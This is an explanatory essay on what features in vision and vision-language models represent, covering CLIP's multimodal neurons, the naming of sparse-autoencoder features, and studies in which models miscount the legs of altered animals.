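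Models of the second kind can answer questions about a picture. An image encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a list of numbers for each one. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted lists together with the question and writes an answer. The encoder often comes from a model of the first kind, such as CLIP, which *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes as arguably the default choice.

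### A unit for Spider-Man

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units in CLIP's image network that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words. The best-known example, according to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, responds to a picture of a spider, a picture of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. The researchers studied these units by finding the pictures that activated them most and by having a program alter a picture step by step to increase a unit's response.

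A spider, the printed word "spider" and a man in a Spider-Man costume don't share a shape, so the unit can't be responding to a single gestalt. A defender of the sparse view could list the three appearances separately, but the list wouldn't explain why one unit responds to all of them. The three things don't belong to one visible category either, because neither the word nor Spider-Man is a spider.

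The unit seems more likely to represent an association than a concept, responding to whatever tends to appear with the same words in captions. People do use the same concept whether they see a spider or read about one. But someone with the concept also knows that a spider has eight legs and that its name has six letters, and the unit's responses don't show that CLIP can tell the animal from the name. Other units also seem to represent associations. For example, OpenAI found a "Middle East" unit that was associated with terrorism, which is no part of what makes a place Middle Eastern.

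OpenAI compares the Spider-Man unit to a brain cell that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. This comparison gives the rich view little support, because such cells are in the medial temporal lobe, a region better known for memory than for vision.

CLIP's sensitivity to writing also caused a well-known mistake. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten paper label reading "iPod". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a similar mistake with a photograph of a meerkat that had "iPod" written across it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5 per cent and "meerkat" 0.2 per cent.

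CLIP had learned to match pictures with captions, and a caption for a picture that contains the word "iPod" may well mention iPods. Its answer was badly wrong if it was supposed to name the object in the picture. Users soon found that more carefully worded options greatly reduced such mistakes, so CLIP had probably registered both the apple and the label, and the error came partly from having no option that mentioned both.

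Another unit responded to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. This is some evidence that CLIP uses the unit, although the dollar signs may have affected other units too.

Looking at one unit at a time can also miss information. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco unit and suspects that CLIP encodes this information in a pattern across many units.

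### Features and their names

A network may represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units. Researchers try to separate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns from the first one's activity. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained some on CLIP. Let h be the list of numbers that CLIP produces for one patch of a picture. The autoencoder converts h into a much longer list, z, in which each number gives the strength of one feature. It then uses z to build a copy of h. Training minimises

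(sum of squared differences between h and the copy) + λ × (sum of the numbers in z).

The first part makes the autoencoder preserve the information in h. The second part adds a penalty for every active feature, so most of the numbers in z are zero and a few features describe the patch. A larger λ makes the descriptions shorter but less accurate.

We can't tell from this calculation what a feature represents. Researchers usually name a feature by looking for something shared by the pictures or patches that activate it most strongly. Han and colleagues show how this can go wrong. A feature they call "Despair" was most active at a patch of floor in the background of a picture. They traced this activity to some spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

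To check this method, Han and colleagues started with a blank picture and restored patches one by one. The patches they had identified as causes brought back a feature's activity much better than the patches where the feature was most active. Most features were active near their causes, but in one late layer about 14 of the first 100 were not. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes that researchers describe how much context a CLIP feature depends on, as well as what it seems to mean.

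The name "Despair" seems to claim too much, even with the feature's causes identified. A photographer might use pills and a frown to illustrate despair, and CLIP learned from captions, so the feature may represent an association between those things and despair. It may also represent just the visible combination of pills and a frown.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested a way to name features automatically. They divided each picture into 16 squares and had one model write a caption for each square. A language model used the captions from five pictures that strongly activated a feature to suggest a name, such as "branches" or "water". Given that name and the captions from ten more pictures, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random, it then predicted how active the feature would be in each square. The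 name's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activity.

Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, image encoder and picture collection, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would be perfect. In one test, shuffling the captions reduced the average to about zero, so the names carried some information. In a small survey, the language model's scores for 14 pictures correlated at 0.62 with those of human volunteers, with a wide 95 per cent interval of 0.13 to 0.87. Other common measures of how interpretable features are mostly did not agree with this score or with one another. A low score may also reflect poor captions or a poor guess by the language model.

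Chiaburu and colleagues asked for captions describing the "texture, shapes, and colors" in each square. So if the language model produced a name such as "water", it went from describing appearances to naming a kind of thing. That's a reasonable guess about what the pictures show, but it doesn't show that the feature represents water.

Suppose a feature responds to furry muzzles, and researchers have named it "dog" because the pictures it responds to most strongly all show dogs. In this simplified example, the strength of its response to each picture is a single number from 0 to 10.

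| Picture | Real strength | Prediction from "dog" | Prediction from "furry muzzle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dogs facing the camera | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 10 each | 10 each |
| Five random pictures | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| A fox facing the camera | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| A plush dog | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| A dog from behind | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On the first ten pictures, "dog" and "furry muzzle" both have a correlation of 0.99, so the test gives no reason to prefer "dog". On all 13, "furry muzzle" stays at 0.99, but "dog" drops to 0.56. Random pictures of buses and lakes don't distinguish the two names. To support a name like "dog", researchers need the same sort of evidence they need for a classifier's "cat" unit.

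Researchers can also change a feature's strength and see how the model's output changes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that autoencoder features can reliably steer an image generator's pictures. If strengthening the "dog" feature made a generator draw more dogs, that would show that the feature affects the pictures. It would not show whether the feature represents the category or only an appearance such as a furry muzzle, because the new dogs would have furry muzzles too.

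A feature can belong to a space shared by pictures and text without connecting the two. *Sparse CLIP* cites earlier work in which most of the features that autoencoders found in CLIP's shared space responded only to pictures or only to text.

### A puma with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models of the second kind on altered pictures of familiar things. They used an image generator to add a leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, and checked by eye that the extra leg was clear. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

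The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All of them answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17.05 per cent on the main test and only 2.12 per cent on the animals with an extra leg. About 94 per cent of the wrong answers about legs gave the animal's usual number. People counted the legs almost perfectly after seeing a picture for two seconds.

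Telling the models to rely only on the picture or to check their answers raised the average by less than three percentage points. Writing the subject's name at the top of the picture lowered it by about four and a half points. Removing the background raised the average to 38 per cent, so the models' mistakes depended partly on the background.

These mistakes are informative in a way that correct answers would not be, because to answer "four" about a five-legged puma, a model has to get from the picture to a fact that the picture contradicts. It seems to use a representation of the animal to infer how many legs there should be, and usefulness in inference is a mark of a concept. But the inference could also start from a general four-legged shape, without any representation of pumas. Stored facts also can't explain the results with the grids, which the researchers had invented. More than half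 of the wrong answers about the grids matched the pattern of the surrounding cells.

Vo and colleagues also looked for the source of the error in a small open model called LLaVA-OneVision. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's image encoder to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. On 696 new pictures, the classifier was right 95.26 per cent of the time. The complete model was right only 49.71 per cent of the time, because it answered "four" for nearly all of the five-legged animals. When counting four or five plain rectangles, the complete model was right about 66 per cent of the time.

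Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides this information with what it has memorised. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier was trained on 5,598 pictures made for this one task and the complete model had no such training. The classifier may also have learned to detect traces of the editing that added the fifth leg. This model's language component is tiny by current standards, so we can't assume that the five larger models fail for the same reason.

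In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested open models on six other tasks, such as judging depth or matching a point in one picture to the corresponding point in another, and found a similar gap. The models did much worse than a direct readout of their own image encoders, and often performed close to chance. Fu and colleagues also report that the models' multiple-choice answers resembled those they gave without any picture.

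*Hidden in plain sight* considers three explanations for the models' poor answers. The visual information might deteriorate on its way through the model, but the researchers could still read it out at every layer with about the same accuracy. The questions might be badly worded, but tuning the prompts helped only a little. The evidence best supported the third explanation, that the language model doesn't make good use of the information. When the researchers retrained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, retraining the language model improved the answers most. Depth and matching points concern how things appear, so these results don't show that the encoders represent categories.

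Later work suggests that the problem persisted. Vo and colleagues report similarly poor results for GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models kept the same answer to a classic visual illusion after the picture had been altered. It attributes this to memorised answers and to possible weaknesses in the visual part, such as low resolution. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) reports that highlighting the relevant parts of a picture inside a model improved accuracy in several model families without retraining. *CounterCount* (May 2026) also examines how knowledge biases the way models count.

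Those results may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Even in 2025, models trained specifically to count averaged 36 per cent on the test by Vo and colleagues, about twice the average of the five leading models. So the failure isn't an unavoidable result of the design.

### Is the encoder the model's perception?

One could treat the image encoder as perception and the language model as judgement. In many models, the encoder processes the picture without access to the question or the language model's knowledge, so it resembles the visual module that Byrne takes from Fodor. A model that answers "four" also resembles a careless person who looks at a five-legged puma and answers from memory.

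But people who know how many legs a puma has can still count five when they look at the picture, and someone who knows that two lines are equal can report that they look unequal. The small model gave only one answer and didn't separately report how many legs there seemed to be. Even if the number of legs can be decoded from the encoder, that isn't enough to show that the encoder represents five legs, because the rest of the model may not use that information.

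The boundary between the two parts is also less clear than the comparison requires. Encoders like CLIP's learn from captions, so language has shaped them before any language model receives their output. Some newer designs train on pictures and text together from the start. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that CLIP's encoder supplies information about meaning that a language model can readily use, but that the language model can also make up for weak visual features. In a person, we might call some of that compensation perception. In the small model that Vo and colleagues studied, the answer was wrong even though a classifier could still decode the number of legs with 89 per cent accuracy from the last layer of the language model, the part that we were going to call judgement.

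So we can't settle what a model's perception represents by finding where in the model a feature is located. The Spider-Man unit is in CLIP's image network, but that doesn't make spiders part of CLIP's perceptual content. And if a language model helps determine which patches belong to the same object, a defender of the sparse view can't dismiss everything the language model does as judgement.

### Three descriptions of one feature

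We can describe the "dog" feature in the earlier example in three ways, which differ in what would count as an error. It may represent a pattern in the image, such as a dark blob among fine brown streaks. It may represent how something in the scene looks, such as having a furry muzzle. Or it may represent the category "dog".

| What the feature fires at | Image pattern | Appearance | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
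| A dog facing the camera | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A dog's muzzle printed on a flat bag | Correct | Error | Error |
| A fox with a similar muzzle | Correct | Correct | Error |

Experiments can rule out some of these descriptions. If the feature keeps firing when changes in lighting and distance alter the pattern but leave the muzzle visible, the first description is probably too narrow. If it also fires at foxes but not at dogs seen from behind, "dog" is a poor predictor of when it will fire. We still need a theory of content to decide between the last two descriptions.

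The distinction matters in practice because people use a similar one to evaluate AI systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's framework from March 2026, separates detecting "surface-level features", such as colour, contrast and simple shapes, from understanding "semantic meaning". The framework places both counting and object recognition in the second group. It calls the line between the groups "somewhat fuzzy", and supports the distinction by citing work by Farah in which brain damage affects the two kinds of processing separately. But Farah also doubts that patients with associative agnosia see shapes normally, so the separation may not be clean in people either.

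The framework draws the line between high-level and low-level perception differently than philosophers do. For example, it counts locating objects as high-level, whereas Siegel lists spatial relations among appearance properties. The framework also deliberately measures what a system can do, not how it does it. This is reasonable as long as the tests include foxes, toys and dogs seen from behind. Otherwise, a high score may suggest an understanding of meaning that the tests didn't measure.

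A low score can mislead developers too. The framework recommends testing a system as a whole, so a model that reported four legs on a five-legged puma would score lower on visual perception. Its developers might then replace the image encoder, but Fu and colleagues' results suggest retraining the language model first.

A feature's name can cause trouble in the same way when someone builds the feature into a product. Suppose a farmer buys a gate that opens whenever the "dog" feature fires, so that her sheepdog can get into the hen yard. She would want to know whether the feature also fires for foxes, because the gate would then let them in too.
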